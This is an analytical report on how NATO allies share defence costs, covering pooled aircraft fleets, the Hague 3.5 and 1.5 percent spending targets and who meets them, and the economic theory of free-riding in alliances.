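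Members of NATO's aerial tanker fleet share its costs in proportion to their use, according to Shephard Media's *Rising demand for NATO’s aerial tanker fleet puts capacity under pressure*. About 2,800 flying hours were available in 2023, but the unit reserved 800 of them for training, so a member's payment has to cover more than the flights it requests. In return, the member gets guaranteed access, an allocation of hours and a say in long-term plans, according to *Finland Joins NATO’s MRTT Fleet* (Smith, 2026).

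The fleet grows when members pay for more hours. In 2023 Belgium bought about 1,000 extra hours a year, which led to the order for a tenth aircraft. FlightGlobal reported that Airbus put the increase at 1,100 hours, bringing Belgium's total to 2,100. After Denmark and Sweden joined, the members ordered two more aircraft. New members therefore help pay for extra capacity rather than just taking hours from existing members.

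NATO declared the fleet fully operational in March 2026. It had nine aircraft in July, with a tenth due by September and the last two in 2028 and 2029. The European Air Transport Command, a multinational headquarters, assigns the missions, according to Airbus' *A330 Multinational MRTT Fleet* (2026). These have included supporting fighters on the eastern flank and evacuating people from Sudan.

Seven allies now hope to copy the model with the Airbus A400M, a smaller aircraft that can carry cargo or refuel other aircraft. Belgium, Croatia, France, Poland, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom launched the project in July 2026. They have not decided how much to share. Airbus' *NATO paves the way towards a multinational A400M fleet* (2026) mentions options ranging from a jointly owned fleet to shared maintenance and training.

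### What happens when a member leaves

NATO's public descriptions of the three fleets do not cover what a departing member would owe, or what the others could do if a member stopped paying. Where members buy flying hours, the obvious penalty would be to stop flying for a country that is behind on its payments. None of the groups appears to have done this publicly.

Most of the known departures from the C-17 group came before it had any aircraft. Denmark, Slovakia and Latvia dropped out during planning, which left the others with commitments for 3,100 flight hours when the contract required at least 3,500. This delayed the start, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Slow Start for NATO C-17 Program*. Italy withdrew shortly before flights from Pápa began, which put financial pressure on the remaining members, according to the same magazine's *Croatia in Talks to Join C-17 Partnership*.

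When a member leaves, the remaining members pay more per hour because many costs, such as hangars, spare parts and trained crews, do not fall. If the full $133 million a year were fixed, a drop in hours sold from 3,500 to 3,165 would raise the price of an hour from $38,000 to $42,000, or by about a tenth.

Membership became very stable once the aircraft had arrived. The 12 countries committed for 30 years, until 2038, and all still belonged in July 2026. They had already paid for the aircraft, so a country would have saved less by leaving then than by pulling out during the planning.

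Membership has been less stable in a group that rents its aircraft. By March 2006, sixteen countries had signed up to charter large Antonov cargo planes through NATO's procurement agency, and more joined later, but only nine take part today. They are guaranteed three aircraft at three to nine days' notice, and in return they promise to use at least 1,500 hours a year together. The current contract lasts only five years, so a member can leave when it ends without abandoning an aircraft it helped to buy.

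### Where paying by the hour works

Flying hours are not a public good, because Romania cannot use a C-17 while Sweden is using it, and the group can refuse to fly for a country that has bought no hours. A government that pays too little therefore runs short of flying hours itself. The other members do not have to decide whether it is short of money, unwilling to spend or uninterested in cargo aircraft, as they would if they were judging its whole defence budget. Cost shares based on national income lack this advantage because they do not depend on how much each ally uses.

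But the rule only covers access to the aircraft. When a tanker supports fighters over the eastern flank, it helps to protect Estonia and Poland, neither of which belongs to the tanker fleet. Each member also has a reason to buy only the hours it needs for itself. Such a group could easily end up with fewer tankers than the alliance would want.

Early warning is even harder to sell by the hour, because a crew watching the Baltic Sea for missiles protects every country a missile might reach. NATO could in theory refuse to share the radar picture with allies outside the programme, but this would leave a gap in its own air defences.

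Lithuania is not one of the programme's 16 full members, yet about 20 percent of the fleet's capacity went to watching the Baltic region in the year before the GlobalEye announcement, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence. Lithuania pays a little towards the running costs through the Military Budget, but the programme's members paid for the aircraft and the upgrades.

Even so, Lithuania has joined the group that plans to buy the replacement. Its defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, said this showed that allies contribute to shared capabilities as well as using them. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the decision is evidence that a government will sometimes pay for a benefit it could probably have had for free. Lithuania borders Russia and may have wanted more surveillance than the others would have bought without it.

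### Innovation funding and weapons for Ukraine

Allies also use opt-in arrangements for things they cannot share out by the hour. The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) helps companies adapt civilian technology for military use. In 2023 it chose its first 44 companies, from more than 1,300 applicants, to work on energy supply, undersea sensors and secure communications. By 2024 its planned network had 23 accelerator sites and 182 test centres in 28 member countries, according to SIPRI. Governments nominated the sites on their own territory, so they stood to gain locally from taking part.

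The NATO Innovation Fund is a €1 billion venture capital fund that buys stakes in young companies whose technologies have both civilian and military uses, such as artificial intelligence and quantum computing. The United States, Canada and France were not among the allies that launched it in 2022. The investors could lose their money, but an ally that stayed out may still be able to buy what the companies produce.

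SIPRI's main worry is that such projects can leave neither NATO nor the national parliaments clearly responsible for oversight, and it argues that parliaments need better ways to track the spending. The risk is probably smaller for an aircraft fleet, whose members can at least count the flying hours they receive, than for a fund whose results may take a decade to appear.

Through the Prioritised Ukraine Requirements List (PURL), allies and partner countries pay for American weapons that go to Ukraine. In September 2026 Secretary General Mark Rutte said that allies had put more than $10 billion over the past year into PURL and other US military sales for Ukraine (The Brussels Times, *NATO allies pour $10b into Ukraine aid*, 2026). About a third of this, $3.5 billion, came from an EU loan rather than individual governments' own contributions. By comparison, NATO (2026) announced after its July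 summit that allies had pledged €70 billion in military support for Ukraine for the whole of 2026.

Allies have contributed very unevenly. In November 2026 Rutte complained that a few allies still bore the "lion's share" of the cost and called for a fairer division, according to Vesti.az's *Рютте* (2026), an Azerbaijani news report that relied on the Russian state agency TASS. The report gave no figures for individual countries. At the same press conference, Rutte said the allies had not yet met the year's financial targets for military aid to Ukraine, as APA's *Rutte* (2026) reported.

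PURL has no equivalent of flying hours. The weapons go to Ukraine, and if they help hold back Russia, every ally is safer, including those that paid nothing. The countries that pay cannot deny the others this benefit without also denying Ukraine the weapons. Rutte could only ask the rest to give more, and he promised to raise it again at a meeting in Berlin two days later.

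## What do the 2 percent and 5 percent targets require, and who meets them?

The allies have revised their 2006 target for national defence spending three times, in 2014, 2023 and 2025, each time making it firmer or higher.

### From a guideline to a commitment

In 2006, NATO's defence ministers agreed on a guideline that members spend 2 percent of GDP on defence. In 2014, only Greece, the United Kingdom and the United States spent that much.

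Heads of government took up the 2 percent figure themselves at the Wales summit in September 2014, a few months after Russia annexed Crimea. They pledged only to "aim to move towards" it within a decade, so a government could keep the pledge by getting a little closer, or by trying and failing. The leaders also agreed that at least 20 percent of defence spending should go on major equipment and related research. NATO argues that below that level, equipment is more likely to become obsolete and allied forces find it harder to work together. Without the equipment target, an ally could also have reached 2 percent by spending more on salaries and pensions without replacing worn-out equipment.

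At Vilnius in 2023, leaders replaced the earlier aim with "an enduring commitment" to invest at least 2 percent of GDP every year, with no end date. They added that many allies would need to spend more to fill existing gaps. At The Hague in 2025, allies committed to "invest 5% of GDP annually" on defence and related spending by 2035.

None of these texts is a treaty, and no parliament had to ratify them. The Hague declaration cites the loosely worded Article 3 of the founding treaty but adds no penalty for missing the target.

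According to NATO's annual spending tables (NATO, 2025), ten allies also have a national law or political agreement requiring them to spend at least 2 percent: Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway, Poland, Romania and Sweden. These commitments do not guarantee the spending, since Czechia missed 2 percent in 2025.

### Why 2 percent?

NATO's own history of the 2 percent target gives no military calculation behind the figure. It describes the target as an "important indicator of the political resolve" of individual allies, which makes it a measure of effort.

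A fixed share of GDP can hardly measure military capability, because the same percentage buys very different forces. NATO's June 2025 tables show that Montenegro and Canada both expected to spend about 2 percent of GDP that year, which was $174 million for Montenegro and $44 billion for Canada. No plan for defending Europe would be likely to require exactly those amounts. A percentage target is attractive because it requires more money from richer countries but the same effort from every country, and because newspapers can easily report it.

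The newer figure of 3.5 percent is more closely linked to military planning. The Hague declaration ties it to NATO's capability targets, which are the forces and equipment the alliance asks each member to provide. Defence ministers had agreed a much more demanding set of targets earlier that month. However, the declaration does not show how the targets lead to 3.5 percent. The figure also had a political use. At a NATO press conference in June 2026, Secretary General Mark Rutte said the commitment would bring European spending level with American spending, and so remove an irritant dating back to President Eisenhower. The United States spends about 3.2 percent.

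### The terms agreed at The Hague

The 5 percent target combines two kinds of spending under different rules. NATO leaders declared that allies "will allocate at least 3.5% of GDP annually" to core defence. They "will account for up to 1.5%" to protect critical infrastructure and networks, prepare civilians for emergencies, support innovation and strengthen the defence industry.

The 3.5 percent for armed forces is a minimum, and the 1.5 percent is a cap on how much defence-related spending an ally can count. A country that spent 3 percent on its armed forces and 2 percent on ports and cyber security would have spent 5 percent of its GDP and still missed the target. Allies also agreed to "allocate" the 3.5 percent but only to "account for" the 1.5 percent. To allocate money, a government has to put it in a budget, but to account for money it may only have to report what it would have spent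 anyway, for example on a railway bridge strong enough to carry tanks.

Each ally must submit an annual plan showing "a credible, incremental path" to 3.5 percent, which CSIS points out the Wales agreement did not require. Other governments can use the plans to object years before the deadline, whereas under the Wales pledge an ally could say until 2024 that it still had time. But the declaration sets no figures for the years before 2035, so a government can plan to leave most of the increase until the 2030s. Spain negotiated an exemption from the spending target.

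The leaders set no new target at their next summit, in Ankara in July 2026. They declared that allies "are delivering on The Hague defence commitment" (NATO, 2026).

### What counts as core defence spending

NATO applies the same definition of defence expenditure to every ally, so its figures can differ from those in national budgets. The main rules, as NATO set them out in June 2026, are these:

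| Spending | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pensions for retired soldiers and civilian defence staff | Yes, if the government pays them directly |
| Research and development | Yes, even if the project fails |
| Stockpiles of finished equipment and supplies | Yes, if they are for direct use by the armed forces |
| Peacekeeping and humanitarian operations | Yes, whichever ministry pays |
| Coast guards, national police and interior ministry troops | Only the part that could serve as a military force |
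| Airfields and weather services that civilians also use | Only the military part, if the government can separate or estimate its cost |
| Military aid to another ally | Yes, for the donor but not for the recipient |
| Payments into common funding | Yes, but only the net contribution for shared infrastructure |
| Aid to partner countries | Only payments into approved NATO trust funds |
| Civil defence | No |
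| War damage payments | No |
| Spending by regional and local authorities | No |

Spending on coast guards and police counts toward the target only in proportion to the members who train in military tactics, carry military equipment, can operate under direct military authority and could realistically deploy abroad.

The net contribution rule stops a host country from counting money that comes back to it. If an ally paid €50 million towards shared infrastructure and received €30 million for a fuel depot on its own territory, it could count only €20 million.

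At The Hague, the allies agreed to count direct contributions to Ukraine's defence in their spending, but the definition of core spending excludes direct military aid to partner countries. The two rules are compatible if direct aid falls under the 1.5 percent for defence-related spending, though neither text specifies this.

### Why the percentage can mislead

NATO counts a payment in the year a government makes it, regardless of when it placed the order. One large payment can therefore push a small country over the 2 percent target for a single year. Bulgaria's defence spending rose from 1.45 percent of GDP in 2018 to 3.14 percent in 2019, then fell to 1.59 percent in 2020, which fits one large equipment payment.

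The share also depends on GDP, which governments do not control. British defence spending grew by only 1.4 percent in real terms in 2020, but its share of GDP rose from 2.08 to 2.35 percent because the economy shrank during the pandemic. US defence spending rose by 13 percent in real terms between 2014 and 2025, but its share fell from 3.71 to 3.22 percent because the economy grew faster.

GDP figures also change as statisticians revise them. Lithuania met the 2 percent guideline in 2018 and 2021 according to the GDP data available at the time, but after later revisions NATO's tables now show 1.95 percent for both years.

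### Who has reached 2 percent

Iceland has no armed forces, so counts of compliance usually exclude it. Among the other allies, three of 27 spent at least 2 percent in 2014 and seven of 29 did so in 2022, according to CSIS. NATO's tables of 7 July 2026 show that 28 of 31 did so in 2025. Twelve of those 28 had only just met the target, according to *Defence Spending* (2026), an analysis of the tables by the Estonian think tank ICDS.

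The next table shows core defence spending as a percentage of GDP. The 2014 and 2022 figures come from NATO's 2025 edition. The 2026 estimates come from ICDS and from *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (Bayer, 2026), a Reuters report on the new tables.

| | 2014 | 2022 | 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 0.88 | 2.44 | 5.33 |
| Estonia | 1.90 | 2.14 | 5.11 |
| Latvia | 0.97 | 2.25 | 4.92 |
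| Poland | 1.86 | 2.21 | 4.68 |
| Greece | 2.24 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| United States | 3.71 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Germany | 1.16 | 1.48 | 2.69 |
| United Kingdom | 2.14 | 2.27 | 2.56 |
| France | 1.82 | 1.87 | 2.22 |
| Italy | 1.13 | 1.50 | 2.1 |
| Belgium | 0.97 | 1.16 | 2.0 |
| Slovenia | 0.98 | 1.30 | 1.61 |
| European allies and Canada together | 1.40 | 1.63 | 2.53 |

Lithuania's defence spending as a share of GDP has risen sixfold since 2014, and Germany's has more than doubled. Most allies still spend between 2 and 3 percent, and ICDS counts ten that are only slightly above 2. Slovenia is the only ally that NATO expects to stay below the old 2 percent target in 2026, although its new government plans to exceed it, according to a note in the tables.

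Allies have had less trouble meeting the equipment target. ICDS reports that every ally except Norway will spend at least 20 percent of its defence budget on equipment in 2026, and that Albania, Luxembourg and Poland will reach 50 percent. According to CSIS's analysis, the average across members rose from 13 percent in 2014 to nearly 32 percent in 2025. The share spent on personnel fell from almost 60 percent to 35 percent over the same period.

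### Did every ally reach 2 percent in 2025?

In March 2026 NATO announced that all allies had met the 2 percent guideline in 2025. NATO then revised the data, and in July ICDS listed three allies that had fallen short that year under the same definition: Czechia at 1.86 percent, Slovenia at 1.57 and Albania at 1.48.

The March report marked all its figures for 2025 as estimates, based on what governments had reported. All three countries had reported just enough to meet the 2 percent target, and DW listed them in March among ten allies with figures between 2.00 and 2.05 percent. According to ICDS, the July tables used official data on actual government spending.

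A senior official told the Dutch news agency ANP that NATO had also checked what governments were counting as defence spending and found items that did not qualify (*Minstens drie NAVO-landen staken toch te weinig in defensie*, 2026). The official did not identify the items. The July figures are therefore better, and the claim that every ally reached 2 percent in 2025 is wrong.

Czech Prime Minister Andrej Babiš said in April that NATO's assessment put Czech defence spending below 2 percent of GDP for 2025, when his predecessor Petr Fiala was in office. Fiala's government had maintained that it met the target. Babiš had an interest in the lower figure, but Rutte confirmed it in June, according to Novinky.cz's *NATO dalo definitivně za pravdu Babišovi. Fialova vláda loni závazky nesplnila* (2026).

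Rutte put the three countries' combined shortfall at about $800 million, against $571 billion in total defence spending by the European allies and Canada. The Czech Republic accounted for roughly half of the shortfall, judging by the GDP figures in NATO's 2025 tables. The sum makes almost no difference to the alliance's military strength, but it matters because NATO had announced full compliance with an almost twenty-year-old target and had to withdraw the announcement three months later.

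The same thing could easily happen again. In the June 2025 tables, fourteen allies expected to spend between 2.00 and 2.05 percent that year, and six of them expected exactly 2.00. So many estimates at or just above 2 percent suggest that governments worked backwards from the target. A budget planned that closely leaves little margin if a ministry underspends, NATO refuses to count an item, or the economy grows faster than forecast.

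Czechia may miss the 2 percent target again in 2026. NATO expects Czechia and Albania to pass it narrowly, after heavy pressure on both before the Ankara summit, as Nieuws.nl's *NAVO-uitgaven 2026* (2026) reported. But NATO collected the data for that estimate only up to 3 June, according to the Portuguese news agency Lusa's *NATO estimates national defence spending at 2.01% of GDP* (2026). On 19 June, Prime Minister Babiš announced that Czechia would not reach 2 percent this year (Novinky.cz's *Říkám věci na rovinu. Závazek vůči NATO moje vláda letos nesplní* (2026)). His forecast is probably more reliable than NATO's, since he was predicting his own government's failure.

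### Progress towards 3.5 and 1.5 percent

NATO estimates that five allies will reach 3.5 percent in 2026: Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Greece. All but Greece had already done so in 2025. The March report listed only three for that year, but the later revision moved Estonia above 3.5 percent and three other allies below 2 percent.

Allies are meeting the target for defence-related spending much faster. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) predicts that 17 of them will reach 1.5 percent in 2026, nine years early. ICDS notes that the official tables do not cover this category, so outsiders cannot check the claim country by country as they can for core spending. Individual governments do publicise their results, and Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, said in Ankara that his country spends 5.4 percent on core defence and 1.5 percent on related projects. His core figure is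 slightly higher than NATO's.

Rutte said before the summit that the European allies and Canada already invest about 4 percent of GDP in core defence and defence-related spending combined, according to The Sofia Globe's *European Allies and Canada are already investing about 4% of their GDP* (2026). Their core spending is 2.53 percent, which leaves about 1.5 percent for defence-related spending. If that is right, these allies have together already met the defence-related part of the pledge, one year into a ten-year plan. Governments were probably already spending most of this money under other headings, since they are unlikely to have raised so much new money in a year.

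Almost all of the remaining shortfall is therefore in core spending. The European allies and Canada will spend about $634 billion on core defence in 2026, in 2021 prices. At 3.5 percent of the same GDP, they would spend about $877 billion a year, which is $243 billion more.

### The American share

The United States will spend about $850 billion in 2026, also in 2021 prices. That is 57.3 percent of the allies' total, down from 59.3 percent in 2025 and nearly 70 percent in 2021, according to ICDS. Janes, a company that compiles its own data on defence budgets, puts the 2026 share at 59 percent. The United States has about 52 percent of the allies' combined GDP, according to NATO, so its share of spending is still somewhat larger than its share of GDP.

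The American share has fallen mainly because other allies are spending more. American spending has hardly changed since 2025. The European allies and Canada raised their spending by nearly 20 percent in 2025, and NATO's estimates imply a further rise of about 11 percent in 2026. Officials describe the 2025 increase as either $90 billion, in 2021 prices, or $139 billion, in current dollars.

ICDS calculates that the other allies' combined defence spending could overtake that of the United States by the end of the decade. It made this forecast by asking ChatGPT to extend past trends, so the forecast reflects recent growth rates, not government budgets.

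### What the increase would cost Belgium

Belgium is a useful example because it is mid-sized and its defence spending is almost exactly at the old 2 percent target. NATO's 2025 tables list its GDP as $686.6 billion and its defence spending as $13.7 billion, or 2.00 percent of GDP.

At 3.5 percent of the same GDP, Belgium would spend $24.0 billion a year. That is $10.3 billion more than it spent in 2025, or roughly $870 per inhabitant. The increase would be twice as large as the one Belgium made between 2024 and 2025, when it raised spending by about $5.2 billion, from 1.29 to 2.00 percent of GDP.

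NATO expects Belgium to still be at 2.0 percent in 2026, which leaves nine years until 2035. Equal yearly steps would mean adding about a sixth of a percentage point of GDP each year, or $1.1 billion on top of earlier increases. By 2035, Belgium would have spent over $51 billion more in total than if it had stayed at 2 percent.

That calculation assumes the Belgian economy does not grow, in which case the defence budget would have to rise by about 6.4 percent a year. If the economy grew by 1.5 percent a year in real terms, the budget would have to rise by about 8 percent a year, because the target rises with GDP. Growth would make the money easier to find, but Belgium would still have to raise defence spending by the same share of GDP to reach 3.5 percent.

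Defence-related spending at the full 1.5 percent would come to another $10.3 billion a year. How much of this is new money depends on what Belgium already spends on items such as cyber security and transport links.

### The road to 2035 and the 2029 review

As a group, the European allies and Canada need to raise core spending by almost one percentage point of GDP in nine years. They raised it by about a fifth of a point between 2025 and 2026, and at that pace they would reach the target around 2031.

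Janes forecasts much slower progress, with the average for allies other than the United States rising from 2.4 percent in 2026, by its own figures, to only 2.5 percent in 2030. Most of the increase would then fall in the last five years before the deadline, which Janes thinks would make uneven compliance more likely.

Janes's forecast looks pessimistic if it weights countries by the size of their economies. Germany makes up a little under a fifth of the group's GDP, and Rutte says it will reach 3.5 percent in 2029. That alone would raise the average by more than a tenth of a percentage point, so the forecast would allow almost no increase elsewhere. But ICDS also sees financial obstacles in France, Italy and the United Kingdom, three of the group's largest economies. Germany's spending could raise the average while many other allies stay near 2 percent.

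Allies will review the ten-year plan in 2029, four years after it began. The declaration limits the review to the "trajectory and balance of spending", in light of the security situation and new capability targets. This presumably means how fast allies should approach the goal and how they should divide it between core and defence-related spending. Leaders could use the review to demand faster increases, or to let allies meet more of the goal with infrastructure instead of weapons.

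The timing fits NATO's four-year planning cycle, which last produced capability targets in 2025. A new American president will also have taken office in January 2029. NATO decides by consensus, so the 2035 targets will stand unless all 32 governments agree to change them.

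## Why do allies free-ride, and would a shared budget stop it?

Allies free-ride because an ally that buys another tank battalion pays the whole cost, while every other member gets some of the protection. A shared budget can correct this only if the members divide the cost in the right way.

### What each ally buys on its own

The standard explanation comes from *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), in which Olson and Zeckhauser sought to explain why NATO's smaller members devoted less of their income to defence than the larger ones, and why the alliance kept falling short of the force levels its members had called for. They assumed that every government was pursuing its national interest, rather than crediting American moral superiority as some did, and worked out how much each government would then spend.

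In their model, a government buys defence until the next unit is worth no more to its own country than it costs. It treats its allies' forces as free protection and ignores the benefit its own forces bring to those allies.

Suppose an alliance has two members, which together buy Q units of defence. The large ally values this at 10 ln Q and the small one at 2 ln Q, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each further unit is worth less than the one before. A unit costs 1, whichever ally buys it. Once the alliance has Q units, a little more defence is worth 10/Q per unit to the large ally and 2/Q to the small one.

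The large ally buys until 10/Q equals 1, which gives ten units. The small ally would buy two units on its own. But when the large ally already has ten, another unit is worth only 0.2 to the small ally and costs 1, so the small ally buys nothing.

Ten units are too few for the two countries together. Their combined benefit from a little more defence is 12/Q per unit, which exceeds the cost until the total, Q, reaches 12. Neither country buys the last two units, because they would cost it more than it would gain. The large ally also pays the whole cost but receives only five sixths of the benefit.

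Olson and Zeckhauser reach the same result for two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis has twice the population, and people in both have the same incomes and tastes. If Big Atlantis spent exactly twice as much on defence, another unit would cost both countries the same but be worth twice as much to Big Atlantis, because it would protect twice as many people there. So either Big Atlantis would buy more or Little Atlantis would cut back. In practice small allies do contribute something, partly because free protection works like extra income, and a country will usually spend part of any extra income on defence. This makes the division less extreme, but the large ally still pays more than its share.

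They allow one exception, for all-out war, in which a government may want defence so badly that it does not reduce its own effort when an ally adds forces. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States was mobilising. The burden need not be lopsided then, but the allies' total effort is still too small.

The large ally cannot easily bargain the small one into buying more. If the large ally refused to buy anything, the small ally would buy two units for itself, and the large ally would lose more than the small one because it values defence more. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore thought that American appeals for "fair" shares would be divisive and ineffective. A spending target has a similar weakness, because an extra unit of defence still costs a government the full price and brings it only part of the benefit.

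Free-riding leaves an alliance much shorter of defence when it has no dominant member, though a dominant member may be right to feel exploited. If six equal allies each valued defence at 2 ln Q, the efficient total would still be 12, but each would stop contributing once the total reached 2, a sixth of what the alliance needed. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that when members are identical and their efforts add up, the total they provide stays the same as the group grows, while the efficient total rises.

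### What a shared budget changes

Olson and Zeckhauser proposed that allies should each pay a fixed percentage of the cost of any additional forces. An ally with a 10 percent share would then pay a tenth of the price of each new unit and have the use of all of it. (Their other remedy was for some of the allies to merge into a political union, which could require its parts to contribute.)

In the example, each ally wants the budget to grow until its benefit from one more unit equals its share of that unit's price. The large ally therefore prefers a total of 10 divided by its share, and the small ally prefers a total of 2 divided by its share.

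| Arrangement | Large ally wants | Small ally wants | They buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each buys its own defence | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Shared budget, half each | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Shared budget, 5/6 and 1/6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

With equal shares, each ally pays half the cost of every unit. The large ally then wants 20 units, and the small ally wants only 4. If the budget needs every ally's consent, as NATO's does, the small ally will block anything above 4 units.

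The large ally can still top up the budget with its own money. After four units, more defence is worth 2.5 per unit to it and costs 1, so it would buy another six and bring the total back to ten. The small ally would then have paid 2 without adding any defence, because the alliance would have had ten units anyway. If the small ally expects this, it does best to keep the shared budget as small as possible or refuse one altogether.

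If the allies split the cost 5/6 and 1/6, in proportion to their benefits, both want a budget of 12. Neither has a reason to block that budget or top it up. Economists call this a Lindahl arrangement, after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl.

But the small ally might not agree to these shares. It would pay 2 instead of nothing, and the increase from ten units to twelve is worth only about 0.36 to it, so it would rather keep free-riding. The allies can solve this by sharing only the cost of the additional units. If the large ally keeps buying the first ten itself and they split the cost of the last two at 5/6 and 1/6, the small ally pays 0.33 for a benefit of 0.36 and the large ally pays 1.67 for a benefit of 1.82, so both gain slightly.

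The six equal allies would gain far more. Each would pay a sixth of the cost and want a total of 12, so all would willingly give up an arrangement that provides only 2. Sharing costs by formula is easiest and most useful among members of similar size with similar interests.

A shared budget can also shift work to the member that can do it most cheaply. In Varian's model, when allies act separately, the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, even if another could do it for less. With a common fund, the alliance could pay the cheaper member to do it.

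### Why income is a poor guide to benefit

NATO bases its cost shares mainly on national income, and richer countries have more to protect. But two countries with the same income can value defence very differently. Olson and Zeckhauser mention several reasons, including a border with the enemy, long frontiers, crowded cities vulnerable to air attack, and ideology.

Suppose the two allies in the example have equal incomes, and one values defence five times as highly because it borders Russia. If shares were based on income, each would pay half, and the distant ally would block any shared budget above 4. Where every member has a veto, the ally whose share is highest relative to its benefit sets the limit. Capping a large member's share, as NATO has done for the United States, reduces what that member pays towards a given budget and increases what the others pay, which gives them a reason to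 want a smaller budget.

In a 2026 analysis for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, van Dam describes how he and Loek Groot tried to calculate each European ally's share of defence spending according to how much it benefits. They assumed that these countries would together spend 3.5 percent of their GDP on defence by 2035, then divided the total according to each country's GDP and closeness to Moscow. The Baltic states and Finland would pay the largest percentages of GDP, and Portugal, Spain and Iceland the smallest. Poland already spends almost as much as the model assigns it for 2035. Germany has the largest shortfall in absolute terms.

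Distance from Moscow is a crude measure, since a Portuguese government might worry more about undersea cables or cyber attacks than about Russian tanks. The alternative is to ask governments how much they value defence, but as van Dam points out, it is hard to get honest answers. If the small ally in the example claimed to value defence at only 1 ln Q, its share would fall from 1/6 to 1/11 and the budget from 12 to 11. It would save 1 and lose defence worth only 0.17 to it. Every member has the same incentive to understate how much it values defence. National income is harder to understate, which is a good practical reason to base shares on it even though it does not match benefits.

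### The infrastructure programme as a test

NATO already had the kind of budget that Olson and Zeckhauser recommended. Each ally paid an agreed percentage of all spending under the infrastructure programme, the forerunner of the NSIP. The two economists predicted that small allies would bear a much larger share of this burden than of the alliance's main defence burden.

The figures for 1960 fit the prediction. The United States spent about 10 percent of its national income on its military and Norway about 5 percent, but Norway paid seven times as much as the United States for infrastructure in proportion to income. Across the 14 allies in the study, smaller economies tended to pay proportionally more for infrastructure and less for their own forces, and both patterns were statistically significant. The study puts the American share of the infrastructure programme at 37 percent, lower than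 GAO's figure for that year, perhaps because the allies renegotiated the shares in 1960.

Cost-sharing was probably not the only reason for this result. Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledged that all the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, which also earned foreign currency from the construction. Because the programme was cheap, a small country could also gain prestige at little cost by offering to pay more. Any of these factors could have made small allies more generous even without the percentage rule.

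The test also covered only how the allies divided the bill, not whether they were building enough. The paper still suggests that similar schemes could solve underspending. In theory they could, if each ally's share matched its benefit, but the infrastructure data don't show whether they would.

Even a well-designed cost-sharing formula works only if members pay. The United Nations assessed its members by formula, and Olson and Zeckhauser found that smaller countries were more likely to pay less than their assessments in 1961, although they risked losing prestige and membership rights.

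### Forces that also serve national purposes

The simple model treats all defence as a public good, but a country can also use its army for its own purposes. Olson and Zeckhauser gave the example of Portugal, which spent 7.7 percent of its national product on defence in 1964, more than any ally except the United States. Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola, a war that had nothing to do with NATO.

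The economist Todd Sandler and several co-authors built this into what they call the *joint product model*, in which one defence budget produces several kinds of benefit at once. Sandler and Murdoch (2000), in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, distinguish three:

- Deterrence, which protects all allies at once. Nuclear weapons provide little else.
- Protection during a war, which is only partly shared. An army spread along a longer border defends each stretch less well, and its commanders can leave some allies uncovered.
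- National benefits, which go only to the country that pays. The British garrison in the Falklands is one example, and the forces that Greece and Turkey keep on Cyprus are another.

An ally that can free-ride on deterrence still has to provide the forces for its own national needs. Suppose the small ally in the example also needs forces to patrol its coast, and values the q units it owns at 1.6 ln q, on top of its benefit from the alliance's total. It now buys two units, because at that point another unit is worth 0.2 for deterrence and 0.8 for the coast, which together equal its cost. The large ally cuts back to eight, so the total is still ten, but the small ally pays a fifth of the cost instead of nothing. If the large ally also had national uses for its forces, the total would rise.

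On this account, free-riding should vary with military strategy. Until 1966 NATO relied on the threat of American nuclear retaliation, which protected allies however little they spent. In 1967 it adopted "flexible response", which meant meeting an attack with matching force and escalating only if necessary. This strategy required conventional forces as well as nuclear ones, and an enemy might choose to attack whichever country had neglected its army. Sandler and Murdoch therefore expected less free-riding after 1967. Olson and Zeckhauser's data come from the early 1960s, when their simpler model should have fitted best.

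Friction can therefore strengthen an alliance. Governments that distrust their neighbours, or each other, keep larger forces, which the alliance can then use. Olson and Zeckhauser advised the United States "not [to] hope for too much unity", because it might prove very expensive. They conceded that quarrelling allies coordinate less well, so some of the extra forces would be wasted.

The joint product model also gives a reason for NATO's rule that common funding should cover only what goes "over and above" an ally's own needs. An ally will usually pay for the airfields and fuel tanks that its own forces use. Those that mainly serve other countries' forces benefit it much less, so it would probably neglect them if it had to pay alone. A shared budget can make the most difference by funding these.

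### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Both models add up the allies' efforts, so a unit of defence counts the same whoever buys it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that efforts can combine in other ways. Varian illustrates the possibilities with a walled city. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, their efforts form a *sum*. If attackers will climb over at the lowest point, the city's safety depends on the *weakest link*. If there are several walls, one behind another, and only the highest matters, its safety depends on the *best shot*.

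An alliance needs all three kinds of shared good. A shared stockpile of shells is the sum of what the allies contribute. A chain of radar stations along a border is closer to a weakest link, because aircraft can enter through any gap. Breaking an enemy's code is a best-shot problem, because one ally's success is enough for everybody.

Suppose the two allies in the example each guard one section of a border, and their security depends on the worse-guarded section. The small ally will build its section only to level 2. The large ally has no reason to go higher, because attackers would use the small ally's section. The efficient level is 6 on both sections, where adding a level to both costs 2 and is worth 12/6, or 2, to the allies together.

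Here the large ally gains nothing by topping up its own defences. It has to pay for work on its neighbour's section, and a shared budget is one way to do so. If the allies split the cost at 5/6 and 1/6, both want level 6. This triples the level of defence, whereas the shared budget raised the total by only a fifth in the sum case. NATO's depots and fuel systems in its eastern member states work partly this way, since richer allies pay to strengthen places they could not protect by spending more at home.

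But the weakest-link rule almost removes the problem among equal allies, because the lowest effort decides the outcome and neither can free-ride on the other's. If both valued security at 6 ln Q, each would be willing to build to level 6 unaided, provided it trusted the other to do the same. Hirshleifer found that the shortage of a public good tends to be much milder under this rule than under the sum rule. He also used the rule to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

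A large alliance benefits less from this because its members are rarely equal. In Varian's model, adding members whose costs differ makes a weakest-link system less reliable, since a newcomer may have higher costs than any existing member.

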